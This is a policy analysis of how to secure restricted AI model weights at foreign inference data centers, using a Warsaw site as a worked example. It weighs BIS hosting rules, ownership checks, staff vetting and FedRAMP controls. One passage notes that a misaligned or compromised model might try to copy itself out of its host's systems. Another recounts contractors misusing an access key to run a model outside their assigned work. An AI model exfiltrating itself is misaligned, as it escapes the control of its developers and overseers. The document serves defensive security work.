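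The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. They knocked out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Cloud companies separate these zones so that one can take over when another fails, but this works less well when an enemy attacks several at once. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services and affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the attack the first confirmed military one on a cloud provider of this size.

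Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on that claim. The US military used AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that nobody knew whether the strikes had affected its work. Iran also threatened other data centers across the region, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*.

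Data centers are hard to protect from air attack. They are large and easy to see, and their cooling units and generators often stand outside, so an attacker can shut one down without hitting the computers. Fences and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground. One former US official quoted by Kahn suggested missile defense for data centers in the Middle East. A commercial host would have to get that from a government.

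RAND's security levels concern the theft of weights, so even an SL5 rating would not mean that a site could survive a drone attack. An air strike can also make theft easier, because staff may flee, firefighters need to get in, and technicians may hurriedly copy the model to a less secure backup site. A host in a possible war zone needs a way to make the weights unreadable before it abandons the building, and customers need another place to send their requests.

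### Worked example: an inference site in Poland

Suppose an American company wants to run a restricted model at a site outside Warsaw for Polish ministries and businesses. The company would use the site only to answer requests and would do all training in the United States. The model is general-purpose, without exceptional hacking or weapons abilities, and Washington mainly wants to keep it from rival states.

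| What needs protection | Likely attackers | Result of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and decryption keys | Rival states, industrial spies, bribed staff | The thief can run and alter the model indefinitely |
| Software that runs the model, and details of its design | Rival developers and states | The thief learns techniques for building or running other models |
| Customers' requests, answers and logs | Foreign intelligence services, criminals | Polish government or business secrets leak |
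| Customer accounts and access keys | Criminals, banned users | Misuse continues until someone closes the account |
| The service itself | Hostile states, extortionists | Customers lose access |

Keeping research away from Warsaw makes the design details easier to protect, because a site with no researchers and no training code holds fewer of them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these details.

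The developer should require SL4 for this model. Criminals and insiders already make SL3 the minimum, and the model is restricted because foreign governments want it. Intelligence services that can run more than 100 standard operations a year could plausibly use one against a frontier model in Warsaw. SL3 might be an acceptable compromise if the developer expects an equally good open model within a few months.

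A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the easiest one to steal, so it makes little sense to require SL4 of a host in Warsaw while the developer keeps the same weights at SL3 in Virginia. If neither site can reach SL4, the developer should at least refuse a foreign host that is less secure than its home site, and should count the extra copy as an added risk even if the two sites are equally secure.

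The Polish state is more likely to seek access through a court order or police search than through covert theft, so the developer should keep the decryption keys under its own control outside Poland. An open attack on Polish soil would risk a war with NATO, so sabotage of power or cables is more likely than the kind of strike seen in the Gulf. Customers should have a backup that does not depend on the same building.

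#### If the model is good at hacking

If the model is comparable to Mythos 5, a rival state may consider it worth one of its few top-priority operations, the kind SL5 is meant to stop. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the abilities of Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, could put advanced hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. Theft would also endanger people who have never used the service, because the thief could use the model to attack anyone's software.

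Hosts now urgently need to protect the model's answers as well as its weights. Those answers might include a Polish grid operator's list of flaws in its own software. Someone with a stolen login can also do harm without touching the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. They had access for about two weeks but took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it in April 2026.

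The model could also attack its own host. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model might try to copy itself out of the host's systems. A model used to find software flaws should not have easy access to the systems that guard its weights.

The developer should therefore require SL5, which no commercial host can currently show it meets. The cautious choice is to keep the weights in the developer's home country. If the grid operator's work is important enough to justify an exception, the developer could serve a small, vetted group from an isolated SL4 site that has no internet connection and can be accessed only from terminals in guarded rooms. This would block many remote attacks, but the developer would have to deliver updates by hand and could not monitor for misuse from California in real time. It would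 also have to accept openly that a top-priority state operation might still succeed.

A developer's published policy may not specify which attackers a host must withstand. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for no longer checking cyber operations against its safety thresholds, although OpenAI and Google still treated them as a core test. A host therefore cannot look up the required security level for cyber operations, Mythos's most dangerous skill, in that policy.

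### Can a commercial host keep out the most capable states?

Experts disagree about how much protection is possible. Some whom RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

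There is good historical evidence for pessimism about keeping state attackers out. Hackers have broken into US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program, both of which had far stronger reasons to invest in security than an ordinary cloud company. States can also reuse tools and access they have built up over years, so attacking one more data center may take relatively little effort. Successful operations often stay secret, so it is easy to overestimate defenses that seem to have worked.

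The more optimistic side thinks a large, early effort could change this. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues believe industry can reach it by 2028 or 2029, though they are unsure whether private background checks are good enough or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand such attackers. They also note that current commercial AI chips do not meet their requirements, partly because manufacturers do not design the chips' protections to resist physical attack.

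Government help would be harder to arrange for a Polish host than for an American laboratory. US agencies could vet staff and share secret threat information at home, but in Warsaw they would need the cooperation of the Polish authorities, which the developer also lists as possible attackers. Foreign commercial hosts are therefore unlikely to be among the first to reach SL5. Even if the optimists are right about when SL5 can be reached, the isolated network they envisage would not serve customers over the internet.

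Requiring SL5 from every host would effectively ban foreign hosting for now. A ban is reasonable for a model whose theft would be a disaster, but excessive for one that an open competitor will match within months. SL4 is worth paying for even if the most capable states can get past it. Those states mount very few top-priority operations, and using one against a data center in Warsaw leaves fewer for other targets.

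## Vetting the operator, its owners and its staff

The 2025 hosting standard also set conditions for the operator, its owners and its staff, because guarding a building gives little protection if the company running it works for an attacker. An assessor would do best to start with the headquarters rule in paragraph 8, because it is quick to check and better security cannot make up for failing it.

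### The headquarters rule

Paragraph 8 of the BIS rule let a validated end user (VEU) keep controlled weights in a Tier 2 country only if the site's owner or operator was a company "headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in" Tier 1, with no exception for unusually secure sites.

The quoted wording allows an operator with either a Tier 1 headquarters or a Tier 1 parent. The Warsaw subsidiary of an American company passed because of its parent. Read literally, the wording also allowed a company headquartered in Frankfurt whose ultimate parent was in Abu Dhabi. BIS looked at the parent elsewhere in the rule, so this may have been a drafting error. A developer that copies the paragraph into a contract should require both the operator and its ultimate parent to be in Tier 1.

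The best argument for the headquarters rule is that if an American operator lets weights leak from Warsaw, US authorities can fine or prosecute a parent company with its assets and executives in the United States. With a Polish operator, they would depend much more on the Polish authorities, who might have no suitable law to apply. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it does prosecute companies that commit fraud to get around them, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

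However, the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to how well it guards a building. This test would have passed a careless American operator and failed a careful Polish one. In Poland, an American company might well hire the same local technicians as a Polish one, and Polish police could still enter its site. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned that the rule put companies from Tier 2 countries at a significant disadvantage. BIS decided not to enforce it amid protests from industry and US partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

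BIS still uses a headquarters test for chips and has since narrowed it in one respect. The November 2026 rule gives American buyers in Singapore a license exemption that a German cloud company there does not get, although the 2025 rule would have treated the two much alike.

A developer whose model needs SL4 protection has good reason to insist on an operator that the developer's own government can punish. If an open competitor will soon match the model, the case for this is weaker, and a strong local operator may be the better choice.

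### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company headquartered in an eligible country may still be controlled from another country. Paragraph 13 addressed this with a test from US defense contracting, known as foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies it to companies that want to handle classified information. According to DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, a US company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information. This applies even if the foreign interest has never used that power, so an investor with the right to appoint a director is a concern before it appoints one.

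The National Law Review explains the three terms more plainly. Ownership includes debt as well as shares. Control is the power to shape a company's policies or operations, for example through voting rights or a contract. Influence is less direct and can come from financial dependence or family ties.

Every Polish host is foreign to the United States, so BIS limited the test to influence connected with Macau or the embargoed countries. The assessor also had to consider the company's finances, any past unauthorized transfers of technology, and counterintelligence concerns about its owners and senior managers.

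In defense contracting, a company that fails the test can try to fix the problem, and the federal rules in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* describe several remedies. Under a proxy agreement, for example, the foreign owner keeps its shares but hands the voting rights to US citizens approved by the government. These citizens must live in the United States and have no earlier connection with the company or its owner, and the company must be financially viable without that owner. Paragraph 13 required the company to show that there were no FOCI factors related to the embargoed countries, and did not describe any way to fix a failure.

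A developer could use a similar arrangement to relax the headquarters rule. A Polish company might place its data center in a separate subsidiary and give the votes to directors the developer approves. This would make some foreign hosts easier to trust, but it would do little for a customer that wanted a Polish operator to depend less on the US government.

The assessor also needs to know who holds stakes in the company. Paragraph 3 required a VEU to report shares, and debts from similar financial arrangements, held by anyone from the embargoed group or on certain US blacklists. The only exemption covered investments under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. The $1 million limit was the lower one for any company worth more than $100 million, and for a company worth $10 billion it equaled 0.01 percent. Stakes held by affiliated investors, or by different agencies of one government,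 counted together.

The exemption applied only to companies whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 stock exchange. A host listed in Warsaw would have had to report even one Chinese-owned share. Listed companies often cannot identify such small shareholders, because brokers and funds hold the shares on the shareholders' behalf. The host had to report these stakes, and the assessor then had to judge whether they gave anyone power over the company.

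### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how ownership checks can fail, though it concerns chips rather than model weights and Megaspeed never had to pass the 2025 standard. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS puts the imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025.

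Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese video game company, 7Road. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. In November 2023, Huang's company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. In less than a year, Megaspeed had gone from a Chinese subsidiary to a Singaporean company on paper. It also joined Nvidia's cloud partner program that November, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Membership gave it priority in buying the newest chips.

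Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as the chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers at the time of its investigation, which began in February 2025. The police concluded she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. An assessor who looked up the directors and owners in 2024 could easily have missed her.

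The company's accounts should also have raised questions. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that Megaspeed's liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion during 2024, while its assets reached $2.98 billion. Creditors or customers had therefore financed almost everything it owned. An assessor would need to know who they were, because someone who can demand repayment from a company may be able to influence it without owning any shares.

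No one has proven that Megaspeed broke the law. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed legally supplied Alibaba with computing power from Malaysia, but that some of its servers later went to a company in Shanghai in violation of US export controls. The newspaper also reported that Li Ming, whom Singapore charged with fraud over other server purchases, took part in major decisions at Megaspeed. Those charges did not name Megaspeed, and Li's case is still in court. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

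Official findings are much more limited. Singapore found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the server declarations, but is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, and the Malaysian prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms a criminal investigation but announces no charges.

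The evidence about Chinese state involvement is also uncertain. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. US officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence recruited Huang, according to CNN reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

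Cooperation between the two governments was poor. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, but Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS agents inspected the company. Singapore also says that Supermicro, an American server supplier, cooperated only to a limited extent with its police, and that US authorities gave little help despite repeated requests. Washington can more easily get answers from a company headquartered in the United States, but an allied government may still struggle to do so.

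Under paragraph 8, Megaspeed could not have hosted controlled weights in Singapore as a purely local company. But the owners of a similar business could acquire a Tier 1 headquarters by buying a shell company in Frankfurt. A developer should therefore trace past owners as well as current ones, find out where the money came from, and repeat the check whenever ownership changes. It should also interview the people who actually make decisions. National Law Review explains that the November 2026 rule requires chip exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data center will not provide enough information about who owns its customers. A developer can treat a host's silence about its own owners the same way.

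### Military ties, suppliers and track record

Under paragraph 2, a VEU could have no ties to any "military end user" or "military-intelligence end user", including through research agreements and joint activities. The same applied to its parents, its subsidiaries and its employees in their professional roles. Hughes Hubbard & Reed read this as covering militaries everywhere, not only those of embargoed countries. On that reading, a Polish cloud company that did research with the Polish army would have failed. Amazon, whose cloud the US military uses, would arguably have failed too. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that result. Paragraph 9 of the same standard referred specifically to militaries in the embargoed group, and a developer should also name the countries it is worried about.

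Paragraph 3 covered the company's suppliers and investments. The VEU had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced network equipment from companies in the embargoed group. It also had to stop depending on products and services that the US communications regulator considers a security risk, including equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The VEU had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies, though these were not banned outright. It also had to follow the same US limits on investing in sensitive Chinese technology as an American company.

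Hughes Hubbard & Reed concluded that the rule would make companies choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The Emirati company G42 had already chosen the United States. The security argument for avoiding Chinese equipment is strong for a network switch that handles the model's traffic, since a hidden flaw could help someone copy data, but much weaker for equipment in an unrelated office. However, VEU status belonged to the whole company, so replacing the equipment at one site might not have been enough.

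Paragraph 1 required the company to show a track record of good data center security, compliance with US export law and respect for human rights, or a credible plan for each. Accepting a plan let new companies apply, but a plan is much weaker evidence than several years of independent inspections. A developer choosing a host for a restricted model should insist on the track record, even if this favors large, established companies.

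### Checking the staff

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. People who could enter without an escort faced additional checks. The host had to check their names against US Treasury sanctions lists. It also had to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in the embargoed group, or for an organization on a sanctions list or on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. Former employees of other companies from those countries could qualify only after the host examined any remaining ties or obligations.

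The exclusion had no time limit and no exception for junior jobs. If military service counts as employment, the exclusion would have barred a Belarusian living in Warsaw who had been a conscript thirty years earlier. It would also have barred most Cypriot men, who are EU citizens, because Cyprus was on the embargo list and requires men to serve in its national guard.

A Polish technician with large gambling debts could still have passed these checks. BIS left such problems to an insider-threat program based on guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The program had to detect and manage threats from people who already had access. For example, a host might investigate an engineer who starts opening files unrelated to the job, and give staff a confidential way to report attempted bribery.

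The additional checks applied to people entering the data center, so they also appear to have missed administrators who work remotely. An administrator who logs in from home may have far more power over the weights than a security guard on site. A developer should apply the strictest checks to anyone who can reach the weights or change the systems that protect them, wherever that person works.

### Whether local law allows the checks

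The 2025 standard did not explain what a host should do if local law forbade a required check. In Poland, the Labor Code allows employers to ask about previous jobs when the work requires the information. Criminal records are harder to check, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an employer process them only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. Poland has passed such a law for jobs in finance, and a data center would need one that covers its staff. The employee's consent rarely solves the problem, because European regulators doubt that someone who needs the job is free to refuse.

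Excluding whole groups could be even harder to defend. EU law prohibits employers from discriminating between EU citizens by nationality, and a rule that shuts out most Cypriot men would invite a lawsuit even though it is based on their past service rather than their nationality. A court might accept a security justification, but a company would have a weak case if its only support were a US standard that Washington has rescinded. Reviewing each person's current ties would be easier to defend and would probably identify more of the people who pose a risk.

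Polish employers must also tell staff in advance about cameras and email monitoring, and the GDPR bars them from collecting more data than they need. The host would need a legal basis for sending background checks to a developer in California, but it could avoid much of this difficulty by reporting only whether each person had passed.

The Polish government has more power to investigate people than a private employer does. Its Internal Security Agency already vets people for access to classified information, and a developer could ask Warsaw to extend similar checks to the host's staff. But the developer has to plan for the Polish state as a possible attacker, and this arrangement would give it a say in who works near the weights. An American operator could instead send some technicians whom US authorities have already cleared, but that would be expensive, and they would still need Polish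 permission to work. Either way, the host should keep the number of people with unescorted or administrative access small enough to review each person thoroughly and regularly.

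## Securing the building, the network and the hardware

The 2025 hosting standard took most of its rules for the site from FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest controls for unclassified cloud services. Paragraph 14 added nine controls and some rules for the building, and paragraph 15 covered AI software. Paragraphs 16 and 17, on shipping and disposal, applied only to validated end users (VEUs), but a developer can put them in a contract with any host.

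### What FedRAMP High requires

FedRAMP takes its controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures. Each control is a short instruction with a code, and many have blanks for the organization to fill in. PE-3, for example, requires an organization to check that people are authorized before they enter, log their entry, escort visitors and keep an inventory of its keys. The organization fills in how often to check the inventory. A number in parentheses marks an addition to a control, so PE-3(3) adds a requirement for guards at all hours.

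FedRAMP selects controls from this catalogue for each level of sensitivity. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 410 controls for High, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. The High list, which FedRAMP (2026) now calls Class D, includes multifactor login for all staff accounts, encryption of stored data, emergency power, and penetration tests, in which independent testers try to break into the system.

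According to the markings in FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, the High baseline includes 26 of the catalogue's 51 physical controls. The 25 omitted controls include anti-tamper technology for hardware, regular review of camera footage, and protection against electromagnetic leakage, which is faint signals that a nearby spy can sometimes use to work out what a computer is processing.

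US agencies decide how much protection data needs by rating the harm if it leaks (confidentiality), if someone alters it (integrity) or if it becomes unavailable (availability). BIS told hosts to rate model weights high on all three. The first two ratings make sense, since someone who stole the weights could run the model and someone who altered them could change how it answers.

The high rating for availability is a worse fit. FedRAMP High requires the host to transfer backups to an alternate storage site. Applied literally to the weights, this would mean keeping a second copy of the model in another Polish building and guarding it just as closely. The developer has the original and can send a new copy, so the contract should exempt the weights from local backup, but not customer accounts and logs.

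### The nine extra controls

BIS listed the extra controls only by their codes. In plain words, they require the following:

| Control | What the host must do | Example at a site outside Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Give people access according to their job | A cooling engineer's login cannot open the model's files |
| AT-2(1) | Include realistic exercises in security training | Staff receive a fake email asking for their password |
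| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the physical entry controls | A tester dressed as a courier tries to follow an employee inside |
| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of forbidden programs and block them | Servers refuse to run a known remote-control tool |
| CM-11(2) | Let only users with explicit privileges install software | A night-shift technician cannot add a program |
| IR-4(14) | Maintain a security operations center | Analysts investigate alarms and coordinate the response |
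| PE-3(3) | Have guards control chosen entrances day and night | A guard is at the door on Christmas Eve |
| PM-3 | Budget for security and make the money available | The host can show that it funded the repairs it promised |
| PS-7 | Apply personnel rules to outside companies' staff | The guard company reports a departure, and the host cancels the badge |

PS-7 was already in FedRAMP High, so BIS added only eight controls. One of them, CM-7(4), is weaker than CM-7(5), which High already included. According to FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, CM-7(4) lets every program run unless the host has forbidden it, while CM-7(5) blocks every program unless the host has approved it. A host cannot follow both policies on the same server. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a contract should keep CM-7(5) and drop CM-7(4).

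PM-3 is a useful check on a host that offers a security plan in place of a track record, though it may seem out of place among controls on guards and passwords. Its text in FedRAMP's *Program Management (PM)* concerns planning documents and investment requests because NIST wrote the catalogue with government agencies in mind.

The guards and the physical break-in tests are probably the most useful additions. A break-in test may reveal more about a site than its written access policy, and High does not specifically require one, although it already requires penetration tests and red-team exercises (mock attacks on the organization).

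BIS could have chosen better controls from the same catalogue. CM-5(4) requires two people to approve changes to selected parts of the system, which makes it harder for one bribed administrator to weaken the defenses. CM-7(9) bans unapproved hardware, such as a technician's own storage device. PE-3(2) requires checks at the site's perimeter to catch people taking out information or equipment. None of these is in FedRAMP High. A developer that wants SL4 protection should add all three, especially since RAND already expects joint approval of sensitive actions at SL3.

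### Windows, guards and the 15-minute response

Paragraph 14 banned windows in "server core areas" and required either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Facilities that chose the detection system still needed guards at the entrances, because PE-3(3) applied anyway.

A 15-minute guard response is useful only if an intruder needs longer than that to reach the servers and leave. If an intruder took four minutes to get over the fence and through two doors, and three more to pull the drives that hold the model, the guards would arrive eight minutes too late. The host could fit stronger doors or station the guards closer, but the standard did not say how long walls and doors had to hold. A developer should set the response time and the strength of the barriers together, then have testers time a mock break-in.

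For construction details, BIS cited three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, the Pentagon's design manual for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. BIS gave the section numbers but no edition, and the numbers may change when the Pentagon revises the manual. A Polish builder would need the actual text, so a contract should attach the passages it relies on.

When planning its defenses, the host also had to consider who might attack, where the site was vulnerable, how likely an attack was, and how much damage it would do. At a Warsaw site, for example, the host might find that cleaners enter the server hall alone at night and that a foreign intelligence service could bribe one of them. Escorting the cleaners would be a cheap fix. But BIS required the host only to consider these factors. It did not set a maximum level of risk.

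The NIST catalogue has a control, PE-23, that requires the operator to consider physical hazards when choosing where to build, but FedRAMP High does not include it. After the strikes on data centers in the Gulf, a developer should add it.

Many operators rent their space, and the landlord may employ the guards. Coalfire's *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by an American company that sells FedRAMP assessments, notes that a VEU without direct control of its data center had to tell BIS who else was involved and obtain written assurances that the site met the rules. Because a landlord's written assurance is weak evidence, the operator's lease should also let the assessor inspect the landlord's guards, cameras and visitor records.

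### Tampering and seizure

The host had to use both software and hardware to "detect and defeat tampering". BIS did not name any technology. A host might put numbered seals on its servers, fit switches that raise an alarm when someone opens the casing, and compare each machine's firmware with an approved version before the machine starts.

FedRAMP High covers part of this by requiring a tamper protection program for the supply chain and integrity checks on software and firmware. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend a hardware root of trust, a fixed security component that verifies each piece of software before it runs. This is a good defense against altered firmware, but it may not reveal a listening device attached to a circuit board, so the host still needs seals and physical inspections. "Defeat" is also much harder to achieve than "detect" because commercial AI chips resist physical attack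 poorly.

Paragraph 14 also required procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", but BIS did not specify who might seize them. Guards and barriers protect against theft, but not against a court-ordered seizure in a country such as Poland.

A sensible plan for a police search would name a lawyer and a contact at the developer whom staff can call at any hour, and describe how to give investigators one customer's logs without handing over the servers. Wiping the machines when police arrive could count as destroying evidence. Cutting the power is less drastic, since it clears the chips' working memory but leaves encrypted files on the drives. Even that may be unlawful once officers have ordered staff to touch nothing, so the host should get legal advice before writing the procedure.

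### Usage logs and AI security guidance

Paragraph 15(a) required hosts to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in 2024 with partner agencies. Hosts also had to take the recommended actions for each goal that the guidance cross-referenced in a basic cybersecurity checklist from CISA. The agencies wrote these documents as advice, which makes them hard to audit as pass or fail. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a host had followed a recommendation to "monitor" something. A developer that uses these documents should turn each recommendation into a test with a clear result.

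Paragraph 15(b) made the host accountable for how customers used its systems. The host had to keep logs, including records of fine-tuning and of use through outside companies' APIs. Paragraph 15(c) limited access to the weights.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging customers' requests with the model's answers as a first step toward detecting distillation. 200,000 similar requests for chemistry explanations from connected accounts look suspicious, even if each one looks ordinary by itself. Investigators also need the logs after a break-in to find out what the attacker did.

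The logs can also become a target. Under paragraph 11 of the standard, a VEU had to keep all records connected with its conditions for five years. If those records included the full text of every request, a site serving Polish ministries would accumulate a large archive of government business. Under European data protection law, companies also may not keep personal data longer than they need it. The host could keep the account, time and size of each request for years, but delete the text after a few weeks unless it was part of an investigation. The contract should also specify who may read the text, since those people may learn more state secrets than the site's engineers.

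### Deliveries, repairs and disposal

Paragraph 16 required the host and the chip supplier to agree on a security plan for shipments. They had to use vetted shipping companies, record who held the goods at each stage, protect the goods against theft and tampering, and check the contents on arrival. The host was responsible for the chips in transit and had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

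BIS was mainly worried that chips would disappear on the way to Warsaw and reach China. A developer also has to worry about equipment that arrives on time with something added to it. Thirty days is far too long to wait for a report of tampering, because the host may already have loaded the model onto the machine by then. The host should report broken seals or unexpected parts the same day and keep the machine disconnected until someone has examined it.

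Inspecting hardware on arrival cannot catch everything. Guo and Tomlinson warn that intense demand for AI hardware has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that AI data centers still depend on some components made in China, and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production elsewhere. A single host can do little about these dependencies, but it can compare serial numbers with the supplier's records, check firmware before first use, and avoid buying servers through unknown resellers.

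Paragraph 17 required verifiable procedures for disposing of old equipment. BIS wanted to keep discarded chips from ending up in prohibited uses or pushing a buyer over its quota. A developer's main concern is data left on the parts. An AI chip's fast memory loses its contents without power, but storage drives keep theirs, and the small management computer inside a server may hold passwords. FedRAMP High is more useful for this concern than paragraph 17 because it requires the host to erase storage media, test its erasing equipment and document the results.

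According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware failures at large AI data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly. Suppliers often ask for failed parts back under warranty, so a drive that once held the model could leave the building in a routine return. The host should destroy such drives on site and give up the warranty refund. It also needs a record showing that every part removed from a server was returned, stored or destroyed.

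### How well the baseline fits an AI site

The US government designed FedRAMP to protect its own data in commercial clouds. That data is valuable, but it is usually spread across many systems, and few individual files are worth as much to a rival state as the weights of a frontier model.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It covers the NIST catalogue as well as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two common forms of assurance for commercial companies. It concludes that many existing controls remain effective and essential, but that the main standards were not designed for AI training.

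The analysis concerns sites with one owner and one user that train models, so parts of it, such as its treatment of traffic inside the data center, need adjusting for a host that only runs inference. Conventional defenses inspect data as it enters or leaves the network or moves between its sections. AI chips exchange enormous volumes of data over very fast internal links, which often have no point where a security tool can inspect the traffic. Inference involves less of this traffic, but a large model still has to run across many chips, so an attacker who gets into one server may find few barriers to reaching the next.

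Another gap that applies almost unchanged to inference sites is in the management network, the separate set of systems administrators use to restart machines, update firmware and assign work. An attacker who takes over these systems can spread through the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive in the building, isolating it, restricting access and monitoring it where possible. None of the nine controls BIS added deals specifically with this network. For a host that has already met FedRAMP High, securing it is probably a better use of money than several of those controls.

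Firmware is a problem partly because so few companies make advanced AI hardware. A Polish host cannot easily switch suppliers, so it has little bargaining power if it wants a chipmaker to open its firmware to inspection. The model's developer may have more, because it buys far more chips.

According to the analysis, standards also give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure. An inference-only site has no training checkpoints, but a host that fine-tunes the model will create some. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model and needs the same protection as the original weights.

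Security tools may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and stopping the cluster to investigate is expensive. Operators may therefore hesitate when an alarm goes off. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends separate response plans for AI incidents such as weight theft. For a foreign host, the plan should specify who may shut down the service, because the operator and the developer may disagree about whether an alarm justifies a shutdown.

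The analysis also warns that standards outside classified settings seldom do enough about electromagnetic leakage. This matters most for a site that has to withstand capable intelligence services. For the general-purpose model in the Warsaw example, distance from public roads and neighboring tenants may be enough. For a model like Mythos, the developer should pay specialists to measure the leakage.

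Until an AI-specific standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation proposes starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an "overlay", a set of changes for a particular kind of system. BIS did roughly this in 2025, but most of its additions were ordinary security measures. NIST has already worked with other agencies, national laboratories and industry to write an overlay for supercomputers, and Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on it.

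Their July 2026 draft does not yet include such an overlay for AI sites, but its recommendations suggest what one might contain. They recommend protecting the gateway that receives customers' requests and checking those requests for signs of abuse before the model answers. Inside the site, they recommend "zero trust", under which every user, device and program must prove its identity and its right to access something, even if it is already on the internal network. They also want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

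The draft also criticizes conventional audits as snapshots of systems that change constantly, and recommends building continuous compliance checks into the data center from the start. These checks would suit a foreign host well, since the developer cannot easily send someone to inspect the site. Adding them to an existing building would be much more expensive.

Another approach is to limit what the site can do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND believes operators could build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software gives an attacker fewer chances to insert malicious code through an update. But such a site would frustrate a business customer that wants a new model every few months and connections to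 its own systems.

### Whether a foreign certificate is good enough

Hosts in Poland, Israel or Singapore may already be certified to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its own risks and choose suitable measures, whereas FedRAMP High starts from a fixed list. The company may leave out any of the 93 measures listed in the ISO standard's annex if it can justify the omission. An ISO certificate can also cover just one department, so the developer should first check that it includes the data center.

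Some ISO 27001 requirements match controls in the NIST catalogue well. For example, requirement 5.1 of ISO 27001 is that senior managers make resources available for security. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, links it to NIST control PM-3. A host with an ISO 27001 certificate may therefore already meet one of the controls that FedRAMP High lacks.

The standards only partly match on penetration testing. FedRAMP High requires independent testers. The 2020 edition of C5, the German federal cybersecurity office's criteria for cloud services, required a test at least once a year but let qualified in-house staff carry it out. ISO 27001 does not specifically require an outside test. A host can fix this fairly easily by hiring independent testers.

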